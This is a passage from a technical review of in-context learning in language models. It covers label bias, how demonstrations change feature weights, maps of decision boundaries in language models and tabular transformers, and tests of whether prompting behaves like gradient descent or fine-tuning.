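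Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, observed this kind of masking in GPT-J and the smaller GPT-Neo on ten datasets. They reworded the instructions or reordered the demonstrations and measured how often the predicted label changed, a rate they call sensitivity (not the same as d′). After they corrected for label bias, the rate was up to 2.8 times as high. With alternative instructions written by people, the corrected predictions changed 43% of the time in GPT-J and 50% in GPT-Neo. Models that look stable may therefore just be strongly biased toward one label. These rates don't show whether the prompt changes affected feature weights, but they do show that label bias can hide the effects of prompt changes on uncorrected predictions.

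### Demonstrations that fit two rules

The strongest behavioural evidence about feature weights comes from Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave GPT-3 prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every review labelled "1" was favourable and about a film, and every review labelled "0" was unfavourable and about a restaurant. They then tested the model on items where the features disagreed, such as favourable restaurant reviews.

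Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, in random order. Si and colleagues used three sets of prompts and 1,200 test items per experiment, and applied contextual calibration. They compared davinci, the base version of GPT-3, with the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002.

Both models strongly preferred sentiment to surface features such as length, final punctuation and words in capitals. Their preferences differed on tasks with pairs of texts. When entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) conflicted with a feature such as shared vocabulary or the type of source, davinci followed entailment on 32% of the items and text-davinci-002 on 66%. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, they followed the intended feature on 38% and 73% of such items, respectively.

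In a dataset of toxic comments, both models followed toxicity about 46% of the time and the alternative features, such as the gender or religion mentioned, about 54%. A result near 50% could mean that both features count about equally or that neither counts, since weights of (2, 2) and (0, 0) both give a margin of zero on every conflicting item. Matched pairs would distinguish the two cases, because the difference would be 4 for each feature in the first and 0 for each in the second.

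Si and colleagues then replaced half the demonstrations with items where the two features conflicted and the label followed the alternative feature. The table shows how often the models followed that feature instead of sentiment on the conflicting test items.

| Alternative to sentiment | davinci, ambiguous prompt | davinci, conflicts added | text-davinci-002, ambiguous prompt | text-davinci-002, conflicts added |
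|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (film or restaurant site) | 43.9% | 99.7% | 7.6% | 99.3% |
| Length | 1.6% | 64.8% | 1.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 8.0% | 56.5% | 1.6% | 43.8% |
| Contains "food" or "nice" | 4.5% | 36.8% | 2.2% | 34.3% |
| Final punctuation | 1.7% | 26.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The test set can rule out a pure threshold shift in some of these cases because it contained equal numbers of the two kinds of conflicting item. Under 2s + 0.5l, these have margins of 1.5 and −1.5. Adding a large constant makes the model give both kinds the same label, so it agrees with each feature on half of them. No constant makes it follow length on nearly all of them, but weights of (1, 1.5) do.

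The rise from 7.6% to 99.3% therefore requires a change in the relative weights of sentiment and source. By the same reasoning, if the test sets were roughly balanced, a threshold shift alone could not have reduced text-davinci-002 to 22.5% accuracy on flipped labels, where the weight of a single feature changed sign.

The results below 50% are less conclusive because the alternative feature may have gained weight or sentiment may have lost some, and a threshold error that calibration missed could also contribute. But the results for final punctuation show that eight contrary demonstrations were far from enough to override sentiment, especially in the instruction-tuned model.

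Other changes to the prompt sometimes increased the use of the alternative feature as much as conflicting demonstrations did. The table below shows the average increase across all tasks for each change.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that name the feature | +15.6 points | +24.4 points |
| An instruction to use it | −2.4 points | +24.2 points |
| An explanation after each demonstration | +14.3 points | +33.8 points |
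| Conflicting demonstrations | +18.6 points | +21.1 points |

For text-davinci-002, conflicting demonstrations had the smallest effect of the four, even though only they included examples that contradicted the sentiment rule. A learner that simply fitted a rule to the labels would have made more use of those examples. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning may work partly by recognising existing tasks.

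### How examples bring out a feature

Examples can also make a feature matter without any contrasting labels. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on lists of four words from the same category, such as birds or sports. It measured how each list changed the model's internal representation of the list's last word, and tried to predict this change from the average of the four words' initial vectors.

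A fixed linear transformation predicted the change much better than a pure rotation, which can't stretch some directions and shrink others. It also did at least as well as a neural network that could have applied a different transformation to each list. Some of the most stretched directions separated food from tools or picked out living things.

This suggests that the models don't work out afresh which features are relevant each time. But a fixed transformation can still give different feature weights for different lists. Lepori and colleagues score a candidate word with vector e as

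score = e·(A′m)

where m is the average of the listed words and A′ is the fixed stretching (they also divide A′m by its length). If A′ doubles one feature and halves another, an average of (1, 1) gives weights of (2, 0.5), while an average of (0.5, 2) gives weights of (1, 1). The examples choose the weights within limits set by pretraining. Mahankali and colleagues' preconditioned gradient step has the same form, a fixed matrix times a sum of examples, although many other computations would have it too.

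The account predicted output better than the unstretched vectors did for three of the five models, equally well for one and worse for one. Most of the categories were familiar, and the lists contained only category members. So the results support reweighting when a model continues a list, but not necessarily when it classifies items from labelled demonstrations.

### Price and quality

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) measured feature weights with the method closest to the matched-pair test. They had language models choose between a standard and a premium version of products such as a chef's knife. A sentence before each choice presented the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a treat after a demanding project, or as practical. According to the psychological theory they tested, people care more about quality and less about price when they think of a purchase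 as a pleasure.

They varied the premium price while keeping both descriptions fixed, then varied the premium description while keeping prices fixed. They used the changes in the log-probabilities of the two answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to price and quality under each sentence. Every model chose the premium product more often when the purchase was for pleasure. But both weights changed as the theory predicts in only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence type. Both changed in the opposite direction in 12%, and only one changed as predicted in the rest.

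Sun and colleagues found that context can change a model's feature weights but doesn't reliably change them as it does in people. In Qwen3-32B, for example, a focus on the experience of using the product made both price and quality count more, while curiosity about an upgrade made both count less. The ten models in this part of the study included GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, so the finding is not limited to older or small models.

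In-context examples appeared only in a separate experiment, with seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues put eight example purchases before the test question. Each had a sentence about pleasure or practicality but no choice, so the examples did not demonstrate how to choose. As the number of examples about pleasure rose from zero to eight, the share of premium choices rose from 49% to 74%. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the models categorise the purchase. However, they did not measure price and quality weights in this experiment, so the increase could also come from a threshold shift towards premium products.

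### The missing measurement

Si and colleagues showed that demonstrations can change which of two features decides the label, but they tested only two older models and didn't measure the size of either feature's weight. Calibration studies show that many errors come from the threshold, but they don't track individual features. None of these studies measured pair differences before and after labelled demonstrations.

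An experiment could combine the two designs by writing each test review in four versions, favourable or unfavourable and long or short. It would measure the margin for each version after different sets of demonstrations. In the first set, the labels would fit both sentiment and length. The second would include reviews where the two conflict and the label follows length, with the same number of each label and the same distribution of label positions as the first. The third would keep sentiment and length equally predictive but make one label more common. If demonstrations affect only the threshold, the pair differences should stay at 4 and 1 in all three conditions. If they also change the weights, the second set should raise the difference for length relative to the difference for sentiment. Repeating the test with more demonstrations would show whether the ratio keeps changing or levels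 off.

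## How regular is the boundary that examples produce?

Two weights and a threshold completely describe a linear classifier, but they describe a language model well only if its boundary is regular. If small patches of "foo" are scattered across the "bar" side, raising one feature can increase the margin for one item and decrease it for another, so the feature has no single weight to measure.

### Maps of 2024 models

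Zhao, Nguyen and Grover mapped the boundary for three kinds of two-class task with two numeric features: clusters that a straight line can separate, a circle inside a larger circle, and two interlocking half-moons. Their prompts gave the points as text, such as "Input: 64 24" followed by "Label: Bar". They tested open models from the Llama and Mistral families, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and two closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

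With 128 demonstrations, every language model whose boundary was mapped produced fragmented regions, even when a straight line could separate the classes. Standard classifiers trained on the same kind of task, including nearest neighbours, had smoother boundaries. Larger models did not have clearly smoother boundaries than small ones, and increasing the demonstrations from 8 to 256 did not remove the fragments in Llama-2-7B. Yet accuracy on 100 held-out points tended to rise with more demonstrations. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the rise was similar to that of a support vector machine and a small neural network.

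A model can be highly accurate and still produce a very ragged map. Suppose a vertical line divides the 50-by-50 grid into two classes, and a model mislabels a random 5% of the points, so its accuracy is 95%. The grid has 4,900 pairs of adjacent points. With a clean line, the two points have different labels in 50 of those pairs, or 1%. With the random errors, they differ in about 506 pairs, or 10%. Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and reported no count of this kind, so their maps don't show how much more ragged one model's map is than another's.

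The maps also depended on details that should not matter to a learner that fits a rule to the points:

- Exchanging the names "Foo" and "Bar" between the classes changed the predicted regions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to prior knowledge about the labels, but a plain preference for one of the two words would have the same effect.
- Five different orders of the same 32 demonstrations gave five different maps in Llama-3-8B.
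- Storing the parameters of Llama-2-7B in 4 bits instead of 8 flipped predictions, mainly where both labels had a probability near 50%.

The last result shows a weakness of coloured maps. A point with a margin of 0.05 nats gets the same colour as one with a margin of 5 nats, so some fragments may come from tiny fluctuations around zero. A map of the margin itself would show how many do.

### What made the maps smoother

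Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 synthetic classification tasks. For each task, they put 8 to 128 labelled points in the context and trained the model to predict the labels of further points. The maps became smoother when they tuned the attention layers or the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Tuning only the final layer helped less. After training on straight-line tasks alone, Llama-3-8B also gave smoother maps for circles, half-moons and tasks with three or four classes.

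The researchers also chose demonstrations from the grid points where the model was most uncertain, picking ones that were far apart and labelling them with a well-trained logistic regression. As the prompt grew from 32 to 256 demonstrations, this gave smoother maps and higher accuracy than adding random points. But the added points lie close to the boundary, where extra examples would also help a nearest-neighbour classifier most, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had begun to apply a linear rule.

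Fine-tuning a model on 128 demonstrations from a single task left its map ragged.

### What a ragged map rules out

A ragged map on linearly separable data shows that the model does not apply a single linear rule to the two numbers. It could still apply a linear rule to its internal features. If those features vary unevenly as the numbers change, a boundary that is flat in feature space will look ragged when plotted against the two numbers.

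A ragged boundary does not rule out optimisation either. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations is optimisation by definition, and it also produced ragged boundaries. A forward pass that performed gradient descent on similar internal features might produce them too.

Some irregular boundaries would also be evidence against a simple lookup. A single-nearest-neighbour classifier surrounds each demonstration with a cell that takes its label, so every region on the map contains at least one demonstration with that region's label. This method could not produce a patch of "foo" with no "foo" demonstration inside it, at least if distance in the plane determines similarity. Zhao and colleagues did not count such patches.

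The text format may be part of the cause. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that models' internal representations of numbers warp where the number of digits changes, such as between 9 and 10. Pairs of numbers on opposite sides of such a change produced larger decision signals than equally distant pairs on the same side. Such a distortion could put breaks in the map along vertical and horizontal lines at 10 or 100.

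However, Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits while Llama 3 has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, and both gave ragged maps, so splitting numbers into digits can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning the attention layers also smoothed the maps while the numbers remained text, so the text format doesn't by itself prevent a smoother boundary.

### Transformers trained to classify from examples

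Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, of a type called neural processes, from scratch to predict labels from a set of labelled points, with the coordinates given as numbers instead of text. These models had 0.1 to 9.7 million parameters and drew smooth boundaries on the half-moon task, so the transformer architecture does not itself prevent a regular boundary. The smaller models generalised better than the larger ones.

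*TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to tables in general. They trained a 12-layer transformer on about 9.2 million synthetic datasets, generated by random causal models and random neural networks, with simpler ones favoured. Each row of a table is one token, and the model predicts the labels of a new table's unlabelled rows in a single forward pass. Its training objective makes it approximate a Bayesian average over all the processes that could have generated the data, much as the task-selection account describes. On noisy half-moons and circles, its predictions were smooth and became less certain far from the examples.

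Part of that smoothness comes from averaging 32 forward passes, which TabPFN runs by default with the features and classes in different orders. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) tested the model without this averaging, giving it one example per class in a plane. The predicted classes no longer formed connected regions. With 32 passes, the predicted regions resembled those of a nearest-neighbour classifier. McCarter also found that TabPFNv2 gave bumpy probabilities in its default setting, even with a single feature and two examples.

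The current version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features, compared with 1,000 rows and 100 features for the first. Models from this family rank first on all seven benchmarks in the report, though those benchmarks score predictions, not the shape of the boundary. The model receives numbers very differently from a language model. It passes each value through sine and cosine functions that preserve small differences, and also encodes the value's rank among the training rows in the same column.

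A model could produce a regular boundary without optimising anything. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a vote over the labelled rows, weighted by attention in one late layer. Spreading that attention evenly over the rows lowered accuracy from 87% to 49%, the same as always guessing the most common class.

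TabICLv2, a competing model, behaves more like the classifier that Cho and colleagues trained on language models' internal states, which picks the class with the nearest average. If the averages are μ₁ and μ₀, an item z belongs to the first class when

2z·(μ₁ − μ₀) > |μ₁|² − |μ₀|²

This is a linear classifier whose weights are proportional to the difference between the averages. For example, averages of (2, 1) and (0, 1) give a straight boundary at z₁ = 1. On 49 datasets, applying this classifier to TabICLv2's final representations gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the model itself.

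### Regression and classification with more features

Pretrained language models can fit simple numerical rules from text better than the ragged maps might suggest. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 models 50 examples of a numerical function and told them to answer with only the output for a new input. In one linear task, only one of three features affected the output. The table gives the mean absolute error over 100 runs.

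| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 also did better than nearest neighbours on all four linear datasets. A method that only averages the outputs of nearby examples and weights all three features equally should do poorly on this task, because the two irrelevant features affect which examples are nearby. Claude's small error therefore suggests that it put most of the weight on the right feature, although Vacareanu and colleagues did not measure feature weights. The models did poorly on functions generated by random neural networks, which have no short formula.

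For classification, Wei, Lu and colleagues used points with 16 features, each a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. A point's label depended on which side of a linear threshold it lay, and the prompt contained 16 points per class. Among OpenAI's Codex models, which were trained on code, only the larger ones succeeded at this task. A correct label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on, so neither this test nor the regression test rules out small patches of error between the tested points.

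### Newer models

No published study appears to repeat the 2024 maps, with one query per prompt, on frontier models from 2025 or 2026. The closest, *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026), tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without tools. It gave the model 60 labelled points from each of 20 two-dimensional tasks and asked it to label a 20-by-20 grid.

The resulting maps were much more regular. They matched a Gaussian process, a smooth method based on distances between points, on 91.6% of grid cells, and a single-nearest-neighbour classifier on 91.0%. They differed from the Gaussian process on about 34 of the 400 cells, mostly near the boundaries. The closest matches for the open model Qwen3-235B were also distance-based methods.

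The newer model may draw more regular boundaries, but the procedure would also hide some irregularity. Garnelo and Czarnecki took a majority vote over ten runs. If a model mislabelled a cell at random in 20% of runs, a vote with ties broken by chance would mislabel it only about 2% of the time. The grid was also coarser, and Claude labelled 100 points in each response, so earlier labels could influence later ones. Publishing the ten separate maps would show how much the vote smoothed the boundaries.

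Garnelo and Czarnecki spread the two-dimensional tasks over as many as 64 columns, each a different combination of the original two features. Claude's accuracy dropped quickly as columns were added, while standard classifiers kept their accuracy or improved. On real datasets projected to 16 or more features, Claude was mostly no better than always guessing the most common class. None of the 252 standard classifiers they tried on the wider tables agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of predictions, so the resemblance to distance-based methods did not extend beyond two dimensions.

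Reading the numbers was not the main difficulty. When one of 60 columns contained the answer, Claude could find and copy it, and rounding the features to one decimal place did not change its accuracy. But the rounding test used wide tables, where Claude already did badly, so it doesn't show whether number tokens cause ragged boundaries in two dimensions.

These failures seem to conflict with the Codex result on 16 features, but the tests differed, so the results don't show that newer models have become worse at linear classification. The Codex models labelled one point per prompt, while Claude labelled a whole set of test rows in one response. Splitting that set into quarters didn't help Claude, but Garnelo and Czarnecki did not test single rows. The datasets and scoring also differed.

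*Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared four open language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with a distance-weighted vote on 19 real tables. Both methods received the same eight nearest rows. When the rows could be retrieved from the full training set, the vote was right 85.5% of the time and the best language model, Gemma3-27B, was right 85.3% of the time.

When the eight labels split evenly, as one would expect near a boundary, Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 3.6 percentage points. When five to seven labels agreed, all four models did worse than the vote because they overturned correct votes more often than they corrected wrong ones. Qwen3-8B was 9.9 points behind when five labels agreed. On a map, these errors could appear as patches of the wrong label where most nearby demonstrations have the right one. Wang and colleagues did not draw maps, but such patches would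 fit the earlier ones.

### Writing a rule and running it

A model that writes out its reasoning can also use the demonstrations to state a rule in words or code and then apply it. The parameters stay fixed, but the rule is now in the context, where each later forward pass can use it.

A model may state a rule that its predictions do not follow. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for both its predictions and a formula for the rule behind them, on the same 20 kinds of task. The predictions and the formula both matched the structure of the data in six tasks. In four others, the predictions largely matched but the formula described a different boundary, and in the remaining ten neither matched. A regular formula in the response is therefore poor evidence that the labels came from a regular rule.

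Running the code removes this gap. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposed programs based on labelled examples. A separate procedure ran each program and kept the one with the lowest error on examples held back for validation. With 200 labelled examples, this often recovered the exact rule for tasks such as parity and testing whether a number is prime. The programs also worked on inputs much longer than those in the examples, where direct in-context prediction and fine-tuning commonly failed.

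In the prime-number task, the model first proposed rules about digits, then rules about remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm. The model very probably learned that algorithm in pretraining, and the examples served to check it against the alternatives. This is an explicit form of task selection, in which the model writes out candidate rules and a computer counts their errors.

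If a model wrote and ran a program to classify the points, the resulting map would be as regular as the program's rule. If the code computed w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, one straight line would separate the labels of all 2,500 points, even if the same model gave a ragged map when it answered directly. To learn how demonstrations change the decision rule within a forward pass, an experimenter has to turn off tools and written reasoning and measure the margin at the first token of the answer.

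## Does prompting behave like training on the same examples?

Prompting a language model with demonstrations and fine-tuning it on them can both produce a ragged decision boundary, but this is weak evidence that the two processes are alike. A better test is to change the demonstrations in a way that should affect one kind of learner but not another.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

In a gradient step, the weight of an example depends on its error. For logistic regression, example i adds a multiple of

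(yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

to the classifier weights, where yᵢ is 1 or 0 and pᵢ is the current probability of label 1. If the model gave the correct label a probability of 90%, the error is 0.1. If it gave the label only 10%, the error is 0.9, and the example counts nine times as much. In a lookup, an example's weight depends on its similarity to the query, however surprising its label was. This test needs a learner with a prior, because a rule that starts at zero gives every label 50% and makes all the errors equal.

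Another test is to repeat an example. With the demonstrations used earlier, (1, 0) with target +1 and (1, 1) with target −1, one squared-error step of size 0.5 gave the first demonstration a score of 0. If that demonstration appears twice, the step becomes 0.5[2(1, 0) − (1, 1)] = (0.5, −0.5), and its score rises to 0.5. A lookup would also count two votes for it instead of one. A fully converged least-squares fit gives (1, −2) either way, because it already fits both demonstrations exactly and a copy adds no error.

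The last prediction holds only if some rule fits the data exactly. If the same item appears once with target +1 and once with −1, least squares gives it a score of 0. Adding a second copy of the +1 example raises the score to 1/3.

| | Full-batch gradient step from a prior | Converged least-squares fit | Lookup by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that count most | those with the largest errors | all must fit, if possible | those most like the query |
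| Repeating an example | increases its influence | no effect if the fit is exact | adds a vote |
| Changing the order | no effect | no effect | no effect, unless position matters |

Yan and colleagues found that repeating "Answer is A" makes "A" almost certain. This looks more like each repetition adding a vote than like a classifier trained to convergence. But they repeated a phrase, and a proper test would repeat a labelled item that the model already classifies correctly.

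### Could a language model contain the constructed parameters?

Shen and colleagues doubt that the parameters von Oswald and colleagues constructed resemble those of a real language model. The constructed query and key matrices keep only the features. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in these matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. Shen and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-J saved during training. Its in-context accuracy on AG News hardly changed while its parameters kept changing, so this ability can't depend on one exact set of parameter values.

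The count of zeros is weaker evidence than it seems, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill the constructed matrices with non-zero numbers without changing what they compute. Shen and colleagues also object that the construction contains the factor η/N, so a parameter would have to change with the number of demonstrations. This is a problem for linear attention, but softmax attention divides by a total that it computes for each prompt.

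### The order of the demonstrations

If an algorithm is equivalent to prompting, reordering the demonstrations must change its output by the same amount as the prompted model's. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2022) showed that prompted models are highly sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight AG News demonstrations in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning, even with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two variants of gradient descent whose results can depend on order.

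Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that gradient descent need not use all the examples at once. Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned on one demonstration after another, which makes order matter. With the two demonstrations above and a step size of 0.5, the results are:

| Order | Final rule | Score of (1, 0), target +1 | Score of (1, 1), target −1 |
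|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) first | (−0.25, −0.75) | −0.25 | −1 |
| (1, 1) first | (0.25, −0.5) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both at once | (0, −0.5) | 0 | −0.5 |

The first demonstration gets the wrong label in its original position but the right one if it is moved to the end. Language models' preference for recent labels is at least broadly similar to this order effect.

Order sensitivity therefore rules out full-batch gradient descent, but not every sequential version. The comparison with stochastic gradient descent and Adam is weaker evidence against sequential versions, because their order sensitivity depends on the settings. A single pass with large steps gives the last example much more weight than many passes with small steps do. Order sensitivity is also evidence against a lookup that ignores position.

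The effect may fade in longer prompts. De Wynter tested four models on formal tasks, such as checking whether a string has an even number of zeros, with up to 100 examples. As the number of examples grew, their order and the balance of labels came to matter little.

### Comparing the outputs

Shen and colleagues also compared the two methods' predictions on four datasets. They prompted LLaMA-7B with one to eight demonstrations, then fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations for 200 passes, computing the loss only on the labels. Because an implicit classifier might occupy only part of the network, they also fine-tuned just the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer.

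One study compared prompting with fine-tuning by counting how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods had in common. With four AG News demonstrations, two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders had more of these tokens in common than the prompted and fine-tuned models did, for every kind of fine-tuning tested.

However, when Shen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, most pairs also had few top tokens in common. By this measure, two models trained by gradient descent would often fail to match each other. The experiment shows that these particular fine-tuned models did not reproduce the prompted one, but another learning rate or number of passes might have come closer.

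Prompting also generally gave higher accuracy and improved faster as demonstrations were added. Fine-tuning needed many more examples:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 512 examples gave about the same accuracy as prompting with far fewer. An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so a model could also fail by not answering with a label. The researchers suggest that the prompted model recognises the task and draws on what it already knows about it. But two optimisers can need different numbers of examples, so this gap alone does not rule out that the prompted model is optimising. Shen and colleagues leave open whether prompting is equivalent to training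 on the same examples.

### Similarity scores from untrained models

Dai and colleagues based their case for implicit fine-tuning on cosine similarities of about 0.2 between the changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to attention outputs. Deutch and colleagues found that this way of measuring similarity could produce such scores even for unrelated changes.

Dai and colleagues scaled each attention output to length one before calculating how it had changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is (1, 0, 0), prompting adds (0, √3, 0), and fine-tuning adds (0, 0, √3). The two changes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero. Both new outputs have length 2, so scaling gives (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Subtracting the original output leaves (−0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0, 0.87), which have a cosine similarity of 0.25 because both now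 include −0.5 times the original output.

When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without scaling, the average similarity fell from 0.187 to 0.102. Dai and colleagues had also compared whole attention patterns, which can be similar simply because neither method changed them much. Deutch and colleagues compared only the changes, which lowered the average from 0.435 to 0.267.

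Deutch and colleagues then ran the corrected measures on a transformer with random parameters. Such a model cannot learn from its prompt, so any similarity between prompting and training must have another cause.

| Dataset | Output change, trained | Output change, untrained | Attention change, trained | Attention change, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
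| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The untrained model's attention outputs scored at least as high as the trained model's on four of the five datasets, so those scores are not evidence of learned gradient descent. The result for attention patterns is less clear, because the trained model scored much higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on Subj.

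Prompting also differs from fine-tuning in what Deutch and colleagues call layer causality. When a model processes a prompt, the change in a layer's output depends only on that layer and earlier ones, because the later layers have not been computed yet. Fine-tuning measures the error at the end of the network and passes it backwards, so the update to layer 5 also depends on layers 6 and above.

Deutch and colleagues designed a version of fine-tuning without this problem. It updates each layer separately, using the error of a prediction made from that layer's output. This raised the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention patterns. The scores are still low, and they caution that the new method also produced larger gradients, which may explain part of the increase.

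These objections apply to the claim that prompting imitates fine-tuning of the transformer itself. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed steps on a small linear model. Those steps need no information from later layers, and the similarity scores don't test for them.

### Do surprising examples have a larger effect?

*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) tested the prediction about errors with sentence structures instead of labels. English allows both "gave the judge a book" (the double-object form) and "gave a book to the judge" (the prepositional form). People tend to reuse the form they have just encountered, especially if it was unusual for the verb. Psychologists call this stronger response to rarer forms the inverse frequency effect.

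Zhou and colleagues first measured how strongly each model preferred the prepositional form for each of 22 verbs. They then gave the model one sentence followed by a second with a different verb. In the second sentence, they measured the probability of the prepositional form as a share of the total probability of both forms.

If the model learns from errors, this share should fall as the first verb's preference for the prepositional form rises. A stronger preference makes a double-object sentence more surprising, so the model should shift more towards that form, and makes a prepositional sentence less surprising, so the model should shift less towards that one. The slope should therefore be negative after both kinds of sentence. The table gives the slopes for sentences whose recipient is a pronoun, with an asterisk where the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

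| Model | After a prepositional sentence | After a double-object sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 | −0.007 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086* |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059* | −0.099* |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078* | −0.078* |

A slope of −0.078 means the share falls by about 8 percentage points between a verb that never takes the prepositional form and one that always does. The slopes for the Llama 2 models and GPT-3 were also negative with nouns as recipients, but their intervals included zero.

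Fine-tuning GPT-2 small on a single sentence produced the inverse frequency effect, but prompting it did not. The larger models behaved more like error-driven learners when prompted. In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) also found an inverse frequency effect linked to verbs.

Gradient descent predicts this effect and lookup by similarity does not, but Bayesian updating can predict it too. In the earlier example, a Bayesian model starts at 99 to 1 in favour of ordinary sentiment labels over flipped ones. One ordinary demonstration raises its margin for a good review by about 0.03 nats, while one flipped demonstration lowers it by about 0.10. The surprising example has the larger effect, although the model does not use gradient descent. Zhou and colleagues assume, following psycholinguistics, that only error-driven learning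 can produce the effect. If Bayesian updating can also produce it, the result doesn't distinguish the gradient account from task selection.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the error signal inside Llama-2-13B. They averaged the model's internal states at the verb after several sentences of one form. They then added this average, called a steering vector, to the model's state on a new sentence without those examples. From layer 15 onwards, the vectors reliably pushed the model towards the form used in the examples.

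The vectors also contained information about how surprising the examples had been, but the model did not use it to choose a form. Vectors from verbs that usually take the prepositional form pushed the model more towards that form, the opposite of the inverse frequency effect. Reversing the verb preference recorded in the vectors also reversed this relation. The experiment does not rule out error-driven learning, because the error signal may work through parts of the computation that a single vector leaves out. But it does show that finding error information in a model's state is not enough to establish that the model learns from it.

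### Does prompting count as learning?

De Wynter's definition of learning is based on a standard framework in learning theory. Under this definition, a learner has learned a task if its error on new items very probably stays below a chosen limit, even if those items come from a different distribution than the examples. The definition does not restrict the method, so a fixed model with examples in its prompt can qualify without gradient descent.

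The experiments covered nine tasks and varied the instructions, the number of examples and the shift in the test items. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than few-shot prompts usually contain. Since 100 was the largest number tested, the results do not show whether more examples would have lowered accuracy. Earlier work on many-shot prompting by Agarwal and colleagues also found that more examples helped, though de Wynter notes that its main results came from a single model.

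With many examples, instructions made of random words did nearly as well as meaningful ones. De Wynter offers a Bayesian explanation, in which the instruction is one factor in the prediction and each example is another, so the instruction has less influence as examples are added.

In De Wynter's study, accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples, and on half the tasks prompting's average accuracy was below that of traditional methods such as decision trees and nearest neighbours. De Wynter concludes that prompting is a form of learning, but not a robust one. Fine-tuning isn't necessarily more robust. Lampinen and colleagues (2025), among others, report that prompting sometimes generalises better than fine-tuning on the same data.

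### Taking real gradient steps while reading

If a forward pass already had the same effect as gradient descent on its context, real gradient steps on the same text should add little. Saka tested this in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) using dynamic evaluation, a form of test-time training. After the model predicts a block of 128 tokens, it is updated with one gradient step on its prediction error before it predicts the next block. Only the MLP output matrices in the last quarter of the layers are updated. The model sees at most the previous 2,048 tokens.

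| Model | Type of attention | Reduction in loss on books |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | softmax | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | softmax | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | softmax | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | mostly linear | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | mostly linear | 0.8% |

The control was a longer context without gradient steps. On 20 books, Qwen3-1.7B had a loss of 3.093 nats per token with the short context and 3.091 with 32,000 tokens. Gradient steps with the short context lowered the loss to 2.922, a gain this model did not get from reading more of the book. Saka attributes the gain to the model adjusting to the book's vocabulary and style.

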